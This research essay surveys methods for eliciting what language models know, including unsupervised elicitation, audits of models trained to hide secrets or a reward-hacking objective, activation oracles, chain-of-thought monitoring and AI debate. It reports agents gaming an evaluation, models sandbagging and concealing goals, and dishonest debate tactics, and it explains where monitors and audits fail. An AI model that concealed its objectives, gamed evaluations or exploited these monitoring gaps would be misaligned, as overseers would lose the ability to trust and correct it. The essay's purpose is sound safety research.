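By 2025 the search for a method without human labels had moved from probes to training. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label a set of examples itself and then trained it on those labels. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximisation, looks for the labels with the highest value of

α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions.

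Each term in the sum is high if the model can predict the label yᵢ of example xᵢ from all the others, so the labels score well if they seem to reflect a single idea. Counting contradictions mostly prevents the trivial solution of giving every example the same label. The number α sets the balance between predictability and avoiding contradictions.

One example uses four claims about which of two things is more harmless. Two claims compare lying with honesty, one in each direction, and the other two compare cheating on a software test with writing correct code in the same way. It is consistent to label honesty and correct code as the more harmless choices, and also consistent to label honesty and cheating that way. But for a model that has learned the meaning of "harmless", the first set of labels will be much easier to predict from each other.

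The algorithm starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It adds or changes one label at a time, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score goes up. Early in the search it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck. Wen and colleagues report these percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Model's own labels | Labels from outside | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
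| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |
| Guessing an author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | not reported |

The external labels are correct answers, except in the third task, where they are ordinary human judgements. The researchers found their results suspiciously good, so they repeated the work with the correct answers removed from the files. One of them also reproduced the results with separate code on another model.

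The gender task comes closest to what a test of ELK needs. The model reads two blog posts and has to say which one a man wrote. The experimenters knew the answers because the bloggers had stated their gender. Five human judges got only 60% right, and prompting the model with human labels left much of its ability unused. The model did almost as well with its own labels as with correct ones.

Optimists can also point to TruthfulQA, where the tempting wrong answers are common beliefs. If the labels had matched popular opinion, the score would have been far lower. But someone has written a correction of nearly every common misconception, so a reporter that imitates a well-informed person would do just as well as an honest one. Similarly, people may be bad at guessing the gender of a blog's author, but the internet contains huge amounts of writing by people who state their gender. The judges also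 did only a little better than chance, so their mistakes may have had no pattern for the model to copy.

Wen and colleagues showed that the method brings out only ideas that are already prominent in the model. They made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model to find the "better" poem in each pair. It did no better than chance, because nothing about the idea of a good poem suggests the sun. Whether a camera shows what is really in the room is a prominent idea in human writing, but so is what a person would conclude from the picture. The method could therefore bring out either one.

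Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method on Claude 4 Sonnet, a large commercial model. The model labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used the labels to train a chat assistant. Overall, it did about as well as an assistant trained with high-quality human labels, scoring better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. Another model from the same company did the scoring, so the result is better evidence that the method is practical than that the assistant is honest. The researchers still want people to confirm that the model has understood an instruction as intended, which again relies on human judgement in cases where people may be fooled.

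### Stress tests

Researchers have since tested these methods under worse conditions. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, describe three problems that could arise in real use:

- Something other than the truth may be more prominent in the model, such as what people believe, a political leaning, or whether a text sounds positive.
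- The examples may be unbalanced. If 990 of an agent's 1,000 reports are true, nobody can pick out a balanced sample without knowing which 10 are false.
- The model may not know the answer at all. A good method should then give a low confidence, but it may give a high one.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) builds sets of questions with these problems and uses them to test both unsupervised methods and methods that train on easy questions. All the existing methods tested did significantly worse than on questions without the problems. The paper also tests two possible remedies. One combines several unsupervised predictors, in the hope that at least one predicts the truth, and the other mixes unsupervised training with training on easy questions. These sometimes did better, but no method worked reliably on all three problems.

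The first problem is a mild form of the human simulator, since a method can pick up people's beliefs, among other things, instead of the truth. The results are therefore evidence against the view that models generalise honestly by default. They are weaker evidence of how often these problems will arise, because the researchers chose questions that would cause them. An optimist can also treat the three problems as ordinary engineering targets, since progress on them can now be measured.

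Anthropic tried to speed up that kind of engineering by giving the weak-to-strong problem to a team of AI agents. Their best method, developed on chat tasks, recovered 94% of the gap on new maths tasks and 47% on new coding tasks, double what human researchers' methods had achieved on coding. Their second-best method recovered 75% on maths but lowered performance on coding. The Decoder reports that the best method's advantage vanished when Anthropic tried it on its own production models, and that the agents repeatedly tried to game the evaluation.

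Progress on the measure can be fast, but a method that works on one task may not help on the next, or may even do harm. A developer can detect this only by comparing the student's answers with correct ones. For the questions ELK is about, the developer would have to trust the method without that comparison.

### An experiment that would separate the two reporters

A better test would give the human simulator every chance to win. Researchers could build a simulated factory with its own invented physics and train a model to forecast what the factory's cameras will show. The simulation records everything that happens, so the experimenters know the truth, but no human text describes it. They would then proceed as follows:

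1. Recruit supervisors who see only the camera footage and are wrong in predictable ways. They might never notice, for example, when a machine swaps one part for another behind a screen.
2. Train the model on a large number of the supervisors' written judgements, and check that it can predict their mistakes.
3. Check that the model represents the hidden swaps and that its forecasts get worse when researchers remove this information.
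4. Train a reporter only on cases where the supervisors are right.
5. Test it on cases where they are wrong.

Suppose the supervisors are right about 600 of 1,000 test cases. A perfect direct translator is right about all 1,000, and a perfect human simulator is right about only the 600 that the supervisors got right. A muddled reporter that makes mistakes at random might also be right about 600, but it would get about 240 of the 400 that the supervisors got wrong, whereas the simulator would get none. The simulator and the muddled reporter have the same overall accuracy, so the experimenters should look mainly at those 400 cases.

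They should also repeat the test with larger models and with more or less writing by the supervisors. If reporters stayed honest even when the model could predict the supervisors almost perfectly, that would be strong evidence for the optimists, though not a worst-case guarantee. If reporters began to imitate the supervisors as the models improved, that would show that the failure ARC describes happens in real networks. The result may well depend on how strange the factory's physics is, because stranger physics makes the translation harder without making the supervisors harder to imitate.

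Several studies have run parts of this experiment. OpenAI's team measured how often students copied their supervisors' mistakes, but the students had no practice at predicting those supervisors. Its image models had learned without human text, but they also lacked this practice. The 2026 stress tests include human beliefs as a distraction, but they use language models that have read what people know. Mallen and colleagues describe an earlier study by Fabien Roger and others that closely resembles the SmartVault scenario. It trained models on measurements that stand in for an outcome, then tested whether methods that had learned only from accurate measurements could predict the outcome when the measurements were wrong. Mallen and colleagues note that the study didn't train its models to know the true outcome, so a failure could mean that the model didn't know it.

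None of these studies appears to test a model on truths that are absent from human writing when it can also already predict its supervisors' mistakes. Until one does, a high score on hard questions is evidence that a reporter can outperform the people who trained it, but only weak evidence that it would contradict them when everyone is wrong.

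## Tests on models trained to hide what they know

In another kind of experiment, researchers train a model to use some fact or pursue some goal, train it to deny this when asked, and test whether investigators can discover the fact or goal. Because the researchers trained it into the model, they know the model has the answer.

These experiments test something closer to deception than to a mismatch of concepts. A model that conceals its user's gender could reveal it in one word, while ARC's direct translator has to find human concepts in a network that may contain nothing like them. If investigators recover the secret, people can probably get honest answers about things a model could easily have said, but this is little evidence that they can solve ontology identification. A failure would be stronger evidence, because investigators who can't find a simple planted fact are unlikely to do better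 with knowledge that has no simple description.

### The SmartVault in Python

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, contains the closest laboratory version of the SmartVault. This test is older and doesn't use a model trained to hide what it knows. It uses short, generated Python programs about a vault with a diamond in it. A protector and a robber each take a few actions, then three sensors check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether a printed list of them includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber takes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, and the protector has altered the shininess and list sensors so that they always report a diamond.

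The researchers trained a language model to predict the sensor readings, then tried to turn it into a detector of real diamonds. They had reliable labels for 5,000 simple programs without tampering. For another 20,000 programs they had only the readings, and in a tenth of these, all three sensors indicated that the diamond was present when it was gone. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random real diamond above a random fake one.

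A detector trained only on the simple programs can score perfectly by checking whether every sensor reports a diamond. This weakness led ARC to reject its own first method. Four techniques outperformed the simple techniques. One of them trains a probe to recognise cases where the sensors disagree, which suggests a failed attempt at tampering, in the hope that successful tampering looks similar inside the model. Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about how close the four came to a detector trained on the true labels. They write in their discussion of the results that none came close, but in their summary table that all four did.

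Other sets of cases were harder. In one set, GPT-4 wrote stories about AI systems that had to earn a certain profit, and some of the systems planned to fake the accounts. The probe for failed tampering did best on these but was far from perfect, and probes trained only on the easier, trusted stories did significantly worse than guessing on the hard ones. In another, the task was to tell whether a program that passed its tests was correct. No technique significantly narrowed the gap there, partly because the models could barely predict the test results.

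So detectors trained on easy cases do sometimes generalize wrongly, as ARC feared. But no AI in the benchmark tampered with anything. The researchers and GPT-4 invented the examples of tampering, and a smaller model read them.

### Planting a secret

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game, in which teams investigate a model without knowing what is wrong with it. The model's hidden objective was reward hacking, meaning that it tried to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted, and the researchers had also trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. In a different game, run by Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could only question the models failed to identify those that were underperforming on purpose.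 Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because people can't investigate a model again once they know what is wrong with it.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, replaced the teams with a small language model as auditor. They trained three families of models:

- Some give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never say it.
- One receives an instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, and follows it without ever revealing what it said.
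- Some answer as though they know the user's gender, but deny knowing it.

The auditor had to guess each secret from the model's responses, using one elicitation method at a time. Some methods only question the model. In prefilling, for example, the researchers start the model's answer with words such as "My secret is" and let the model finish the sentence. Other methods read the model's internals. The logit lens converts activations from the middle of the network into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. Sparse autoencoders split activations into features that people can often describe.

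Prefilling, and a related method in which the model writes the user's side of the conversation, succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Methods that read the model's internals also helped on these two tasks, but less. When the auditor asked directly for the secret word, almost every method failed, although prefilling worked notably better if the prompt also asked for the word in another language.

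Cywiński and colleagues say the methods that read a model's internals did worse because a model can refuse a question without using the secret, in which case its activations don't contain it. ARC asks only for knowledge that a model is using, so a tool that misses an unused secret hasn't failed by ARC's standard, though the model's owner would still want to know the secret.

In an earlier draft of the paper, the methods that read a model's internals looked much better at finding the secret word. The researchers had trained those models on little except the secret, which left an unrealistically clear trace in their activations. They fixed this by mixing in ten times as much ordinary conversation. A planted secret may be easy to find for reasons that wouldn't apply to one a model learned in ordinary training.

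### Models that describe activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained several on about a million examples. Some examples are questions about the instructions the examined model received, others are yes-or-no questions about a text it read, and the rest require the oracle to predict the words just before or after those the activations came from.

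The oracle resembles ARC's reporter and could fail in a similar way. It might reconstruct the text the examined model was reading and answer as any reader of that text would, much as the human simulator does. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested oracles on secrets that don't appear in the text. On an enlarged set of secret-word models, their oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads internals. On the encoded instruction, it scored 59%, compared with 52%, but prefilling still did much better.

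The researchers also trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave the oracle only the activations from a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked for her favourite food. The oracle was right about 14% of the time on freely available models, up from 5% without oracle training, and 35% of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked directly, the freely available models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly. Oracles also give wrong answers confidently, because they aren't trained to express doubt.

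Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, took a different approach. One model writes a description d of an activation h, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. After a supervised start, training lowers the error

‖h − r(d)‖²,

where r(d) is the rebuilt activation. People's beliefs don't enter this formula, so it doesn't directly reward a human simulator. It doesn't reward true descriptions either. Repeating the original text word for word could also give a low error.

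Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the method on knowledge that nobody had planted. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. They asked in 32 different ways, and with almost all of them the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. It had apparently recognised things that it couldn't report. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone. This could mean that the gap between what models know and what they can say shrinks as they improve, or only that the questions were too easy for Opus.

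The method did less well on questions about causes. Bazzani and Mossing gave the model misleading hints and tried to tell from the descriptions whether a hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor a better design improved the results, perhaps because the activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Longer training also made the descriptions less useful for dating books, though it improved reconstruction. Still, using the descriptions can require little compute. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered words that models had learned to conceal. On three of their four datasets, they did almost as well when they described only 5% of the positions in a text.

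In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which may explain why some knowledge is easier to elicit than the rest. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), their method finds the concepts a model is ready to put into words by measuring an activation's average effect, across many contexts, on what the model later writes. They argue that the model can report these concepts and reason with them deliberately, while most of its processing is automatic and inaccessible. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the difference with a person who can describe a plan to go shopping but not the brain activity that adjusts their posture.

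If they are right, planted secrets are probably part of the knowledge that a model is ready to express. The knowledge that most worried ARC could be in the rest, and better results on planted secrets would then be weak evidence of how hard that knowledge is to elicit.

### What helps an investigator most

For the AuditBench benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some favour Russia's interests when they discuss policy, for example, and others give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Half the models learned their behaviour from examples and half from invented documents that describe it. The team then used two methods, one stricter than the other, to train the models not to confess.

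The investigator is an AI agent that questions a model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeds if any of the ten is right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools. These are some of the overall results:

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Reads or changes internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many generated passages for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
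| Many generated prompts for the user's side of a conversation | No | 53.2% |
| Many generated openings for the model's answer | No | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tools only prompted the model. They worked much better when another AI model wrote the prompts, because the agent rarely used the same techniques well by itself. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, tools that read or changed the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest models, success averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

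One of these failures shows why information about a model's internals may not be enough. A model wrote answers that worked only on the test cases and presented them as complete solutions. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent, which saw this evidence, kept asking general questions about code and missed the behaviour. The agent did better with the model that praises Anthropic's researchers. Asked to write messages as a user, that model wrote as people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different companies, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model had learned it.

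A developer would have a harder job than this agent. Every model in the benchmark hides something, the agent knows it, and an investigation can count as successful even with nine wrong guesses. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models hide something serious, and that an audit catches 58% of those and raises false alarms on 20% of the rest. It would flag 29 models correctly and 190 wrongly, so about 13% of its alarms would be right. The false-alarm rate is invented, and the benchmark can't be used to measure a real one because it has no models without a planted behaviour.

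### Secrets from ordinary training

Some developers train models to conceal things for commercial or political reasons. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes answer correctly. They wrote 90 questions with the help of other AI models and collected more than 1,500 facts that good answers would mention.

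One of the two main models mentioned 26% of these facts over ten attempts at each question. After training on general examples of honesty, it mentioned 73%. None of those examples concerned the censored subjects, so the model must already have known the facts. Two methods that need no training also worked well, including on three much larger models. In the first, the model sees truthful answers to unrelated questions before the real one. In the second, it continues a document instead of answering as an assistant. No method removed all the falsehoods.

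Casademunt and colleagues suspect that some of the best methods work more by interfering with the model's ability to hide things than by encouraging honesty. For example, training on ordinary conversations also made the answers more truthful. When choosing questions, they preferred ones that a model sometimes answered correctly, which favours knowledge that is easier to elicit.

The researchers also asked the models to judge their own answers. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work, the censored model spotted falsehoods nearly as well as an uncensored one. Asking it to confess to inaccuracies in its own last response was less reliable. The larger model confessed to false answers but also to more of its true ones, and the smaller model confessed more often after true answers than after false ones.

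Some researchers train models to confess by rewarding them for admitting, in a later interview, that they have been deceptive. The general honesty examples in this study included such confessions. Choosing these examples requires knowing which answers were deceptive. Nobody knows that in the cases ELK is about, so this method also relies on easy-to-hard generalisation. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that models' disclosure of their failures is unstable under reinforcement learning, though it studies a controlled setting and doesn't establish how often this happens in practice.

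### What the recovered secrets are worth

Optimists can point to quick progress with fairly ordinary methods. The success rate for reading the secret word from a model's internals rose from 4% to 21% between two papers published about two months apart. Simple prompts worked on some of the largest freely available models, and Casademunt and colleagues suggest that detecting lies "may be a surprisingly easy problem". If the systems companies build could put most of what they know into words, these methods address much of what ELK would be needed for.

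Sceptics can find most of their arguments in the same researchers' work. Cywiński and colleagues warn that their models learned their secrets in a single round of training, and that secrets which arise more naturally may be more spread out in the network and harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues make a similar point about their models' hidden behaviours. The investigators also had a good idea of what they were looking for, such as a word or a gender. A method that works by disrupting concealment may also fail on a model that conceals things more competently.

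The censored models partly address this, because the researchers didn't plant those secrets. But people had written the facts down before any model learned them, so the study, like the tests on common misconceptions, can't distinguish ARC's two reporters.

People could express all these secrets in words, but this is a less serious limitation because narrow elicitation only requires answers of that kind. It matters more that the network almost certainly represented the secrets in a form close to the human one, since they came from human language. The results are a good reason to lower one's estimate of how hard it is to make a model report what it could put into words, but they should barely change one's estimate of how hard it is to translate a network's representations into human terms.

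### How far developers rely on these methods

Bazzani and Mossing write that auditors commonly use natural language autoencoders before a model's release, although their examples all come from Anthropic, where Mossing works. While Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.8, its researchers used the autoencoders to find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about how somebody would grade it, even though neither the prompt nor the model's output had mentioned grading.

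Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes as it works towards an answer. This text is in human language, so they don't have to interpret activations. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that monitoring had long been important to how it develops models, and that it was expanding its monitoring of written reasoning. The following month OpenAI said the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI describes preserving its ability to monitor written reasoning as a core research goal.

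If written reasoning becomes less informative, developers will depend more on tools that read activations, and those tools' descriptions often contain false claims. Bazzani and Mossing made their descriptions more accurate by having another AI model reward true claims and penalise false ones, but that model could judge only the claims it could check against the text.

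## Whether the problem can be avoided by using weaker AI and breaking up tasks

If developers can't confirm a tool's output about a model's thoughts, they could try not to depend on such output. Some optimists hope to do this by delaying superhuman AI until weaker systems have helped with the rest of alignment research, using those systems only for work that people can check piece by piece.

This approach can work only if breaking up tasks lets people oversee AI reliably without ELK, and if the AI they can oversee is good enough at alignment research to complete that research.

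### Keeping every step checkable

The main methods are debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and recursive reward modelling, in which people train AI assistants on questions they can mark themselves and then use those assistants to evaluate harder work. Someone who can't judge a bridge design, for instance, might have one assistant check the loads and another check the strength of the steel. Christiano and colleagues describe the idea behind both methods, which is to train AI only on tasks that developers can split repeatedly until a person can evaluate the smallest subtasks directly.

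Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. A human expert has to decide whether the change is correct but doesn't want to read all of it, so a second AI looks for flaws:

1. The reviewing AI claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The coding AI traces the function step by step and argues that the value is right.
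3. The reviewing AI picks out a single step, which calls a library (code written elsewhere), and disputes what the library does.
4. The coding AI cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewing AI replies that the company runs a different version from the one in the documentation.
6. The expert looks up the version number.

The expert settles the dispute without understanding the whole change, and nobody has to read the reviewing AI's internals to find out what it knows, because it wins by revealing the flaw. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on this kind of research, describes the hope that every answer people rely on will depend on something a human fully understood, with little deference to the model.

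Debate and ELK had similar aims. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described their goal as a mechanism for learning anything a model knows. Debate was supposed to bring this knowledge out through competition. But a reviewing AI can only win by revealing a flaw if it can find one.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, using physics problems among others. They found several dishonest tactics and changed the rules to prevent them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous claim and later pretend to have meant whatever was most convenient. If the debaters are AIs, this can be prevented by saving a copy of the debater when it makes the claim. The opponent can then question the copy, which has no record of the later arguments.

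They had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the fatal error.

In a simplified example, two debaters argue about whether RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography, is prime. A well-known test shows that it isn't, without finding its factors. The honest debater presents this test and a proof that it works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it must be prime. One of those two claims is false, but anyone who could reliably identify the false one could also factor RSA-2048, which is far beyond any known method. The dishonest debater can also insist that the honest debater's proof contains an error.

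Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate, because a judge might accept that checking the proof is much easier than finding the factors. They worried more about the physics problems, where a dishonest debater could repeatedly choose a claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, but would have only about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. If ten such claims are independent, the chance that they are all true when the answer is wrong is about 1 in 1,000. The debater can therefore count on having at least one useful false claim to argue from, without knowing which it is.

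Honest arguments can look much the same. When Barnes and Christiano had worked out less than half of some honest arguments, each already contained around 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims.

### Oversight as a matter of degree

Barnes and Christiano call this a quantitative limitation. They think people can trust an argument if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it. Suppose a judge checks ten random steps of a 1,000-step argument. If a single flawed step can overturn the conclusion, the judge has a 1% chance of finding it. If it takes at least 100 flawed steps, the judge has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding one in a bad argument.

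Debate looked much more powerful in the original theory, which assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Under that assumption, a judge who can make only quick checks can still reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Real debaters have limited power, and Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can then essentially trust only what they could verify with the debaters' own computing resources. Debate still lets people check more than they could alone, but how much more depends on what developers spend on computing power.

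On this view, a developer can ask how large a task people can still check, at what cost, and how many errors they will miss, rather than whether people can oversee the system at all. Rare checks can deter deception if the penalties are high. Suppose a system gains 1 point whenever it gets away with deception, and an audit catches it 1% of the time. Deception then loses it points on average if the penalty is more than 99 points. That may be good enough for a moderately capable AI that developers need for only a few years.

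This calculation has two weaknesses. A system that is rarely penalized may be slow to learn from the penalty. More importantly, the calculation assumes that an audit discovers the truth, whereas ELK concerns cases where the auditors could look for as long as they liked and still wrongly believe that the diamond was safe.

### Estimating the chance of a flaw

Prover-estimator debate, the method Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, changes the rules so that an honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, answers a question and divides her argument into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely they are to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach something a person can judge. If Bob gave that last claim a probability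 p and Alice called it too low, her reward is

outcome − p,

where the outcome is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 if not. If she called p too high, the sign is reversed. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers. Alice also earns smaller rewards in earlier rounds for spotting that Bob's new probabilities contradict his previous ones.

Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a probability of 0.9. If Alice picks one and calls 0.9 too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the other. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so hiding the flaw doesn't help her.

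Bob can use the same rule to attack an honest argument. If all ten subclaims are true and Alice's conclusion depends on every one of them, he can give each a probability of 0.9 and claim that exactly one is false. Her conclusion then appears certain to be wrong, even though each of his probabilities is off by only 0.1.

Alice therefore needs an argument that small doubts about its parts can't overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being changed, then

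chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε.

In Bob's trick, ε is 0.1 and the conclusion certainly changes, so ρ must be at least 10. Alice's argument is more stable if she claims that most studies support a drug and 40 out of 60 do. Ten of the 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. If any ten are equally likely to be wrong, each study has a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. An argument that needed all 60 studies to be right would have a ρ of 60.

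Stability also affects how many debates training requires. If an argument has d layers of subclaims, developers need on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful training signal. Suppose the argument has five layers, and each claim rests on three subclaims that are all true. If each claim needs all three, ρ is 3 and ρᵈ is 243, which is also the number of claims in the bottom layer. If any two are enough, ρ is 1.5 and ρᵈ is about 8.

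Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under these rules, Alice can guarantee herself a certain average reward by being honest, whatever Bob does, if she has a stable argument and can correctly answer every subclaim in it. They also prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that takes comparable computing effort and limits her average reward according to how often her answers are right. So if training brings both to their best strategies, with Bob responding to Alice's, nearly all of her answers should be correct. The rules may reject true conclusions that have only unstable arguments, which makes the method less useful but not less safe.

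The proof leaves several practical problems unsolved. Bob's effort is comparable to Alice's only if she uses few subclaims at each step. The bound on Bob's effort includes the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims, and this factor is 512 for three subclaims but about a billion for ten. The proof also uses the correct answers to build Bob's strategy, so it shows that a good strategy exists, but not that training will find it. The guarantee is for the average question, so judges may still be wrong about particular ones.

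Irving did this work at the UK government's AI Security Institute and also co-wrote a 2025 sketch of a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use, and this one combines theory with experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think prover-estimator debate is a useful contribution to the safety case but say the sketch has "a lot more holes to fill". Two of these holes are systematic errors in people's judgements and the possibility that debaters will hide information in their subclaims.

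### Where ELK returns

Prover-estimator debate assumes that the AI can answer every subclaim and that people can correctly judge the smallest ones, but a model's knowledge may not break down into such subclaims. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowing something through step-by-step reasoning and knowing it by generalising from data. An experienced doctor might rightly be 90% sure of a diagnosis but unable to write an argument that a patient could check line by line. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI's reasoning can be short in its own terms but too long to write out in a form people can judge.

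Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions are like this. To supervise them, people would have to either find a restricted kind of argument whose flaws debaters can reliably find, or be able to trust what the model has learned from data. A year later, Christiano and his co-authors at ARC worked on much the same problem, which they called ELK.

Their report also assumes, for the sake of argument, that debate and similar methods work as well as anyone could hope. AI assistants then help people learn much new science, which people use to label more complicated SmartVault cases. But training a predictor directly may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than doing science, even with automated scientists. The predictor might know a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the camera and that neither the people nor their assistants have discovered. A reporter trained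 on their labels could still learn to say what the best-informed human would believe.

The assistants might catch up if developers spent enough on them, but developers who pay much more for checkable steps may fall behind those who don't.

Developers can also lose the protection by training the parts of a task end to end, which means rewarding each part for the outcome of the whole task. Suppose one AI chooses the vault's locks and another adjusts its camera, and both earn a reward when the final footage looks good. The second AI may learn adjustments that hide thefts. The task still looks divided into manageable steps, but nobody has evaluated the camera adjustments by themselves, and the difference between a useful adjustment and a harmful one appears only in the AI's internal computation. Christiano and colleagues say that one of the main benefits of studying ELK is learning when this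 kind of training is unsafe.

Even if people evaluate every step, their last check may depend on evidence the AI controls. A debate about the diamond could end with a person looking at the footage. The opposing AI can object that the camera is showing a fake, but it has to point to something else the person can check. Christiano and colleagues suggest using debate to choose between possible futures, with the debaters supporting their predictions with answers obtained through ELK. Debate then helps people decide what to ask, but they still need an honest reporter to answer.

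These are strong reasons to doubt that breaking up tasks will work for arbitrarily capable AI. They matter less if it only needs to work until AI can do alignment research.

### Leike's case for automating alignment research

Jan Leike, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI who now works at Anthropic, argues for this approach in *Alignment Is Not Solved But Increasingly Looks Solvable*. The wiki page *Jan Leike* summarizes his reasoning. He thinks developers are doing a fairly good job of aligning existing AI. If they can become really confident in systems slightly short of superintelligence, those systems could put thousands of researcher-years into the harder problem of aligning superintelligence within a few months.

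The summary's author agrees that this is the best hope, but says it depends on two assumptions. The first is that today's alignment is deep and not superficial good behaviour. The second is that there is a "golden middle", where AI is simple enough to align fully and clever enough to do useful research on superintelligence.

Whether the second assumption holds depends on what the research requires. In April, Leike (2026) wrote on X that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and that evaluating it takes research taste. He said this was why Anthropic had its automated researchers work on oversight, where progress would let them move on to vaguer problems that people can supervise only weakly. That order of work is sensible, but the early results were mixed, since the best weak-to-strong method the agents found lost its advantage on Anthropic's production models.

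### Research with a score

A later experiment went better. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that worked on ten known failures, including flattering users, inventing facts, and making statements that contradict the model's internal knowledge.

Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, and train a small model with it for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks and combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that halved the problem on two benchmarks but did nothing on a third scored zero. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

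For each of the ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In separate week-long runs on models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, agents reduced all ten failures together.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method outperformed the best human idea on all seven, and needed 6.4 hours on average to do so. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a direct comparison.

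Chen and colleagues chose these tasks because people could grade all of them. They contrast the tasks with work that is hard to supervise, and name ELK as an example. Their results are therefore good evidence that AI can help fix failures people already know how to measure, but they provide little evidence about whether an AI could find a way to elicit knowledge when nobody can measure success.

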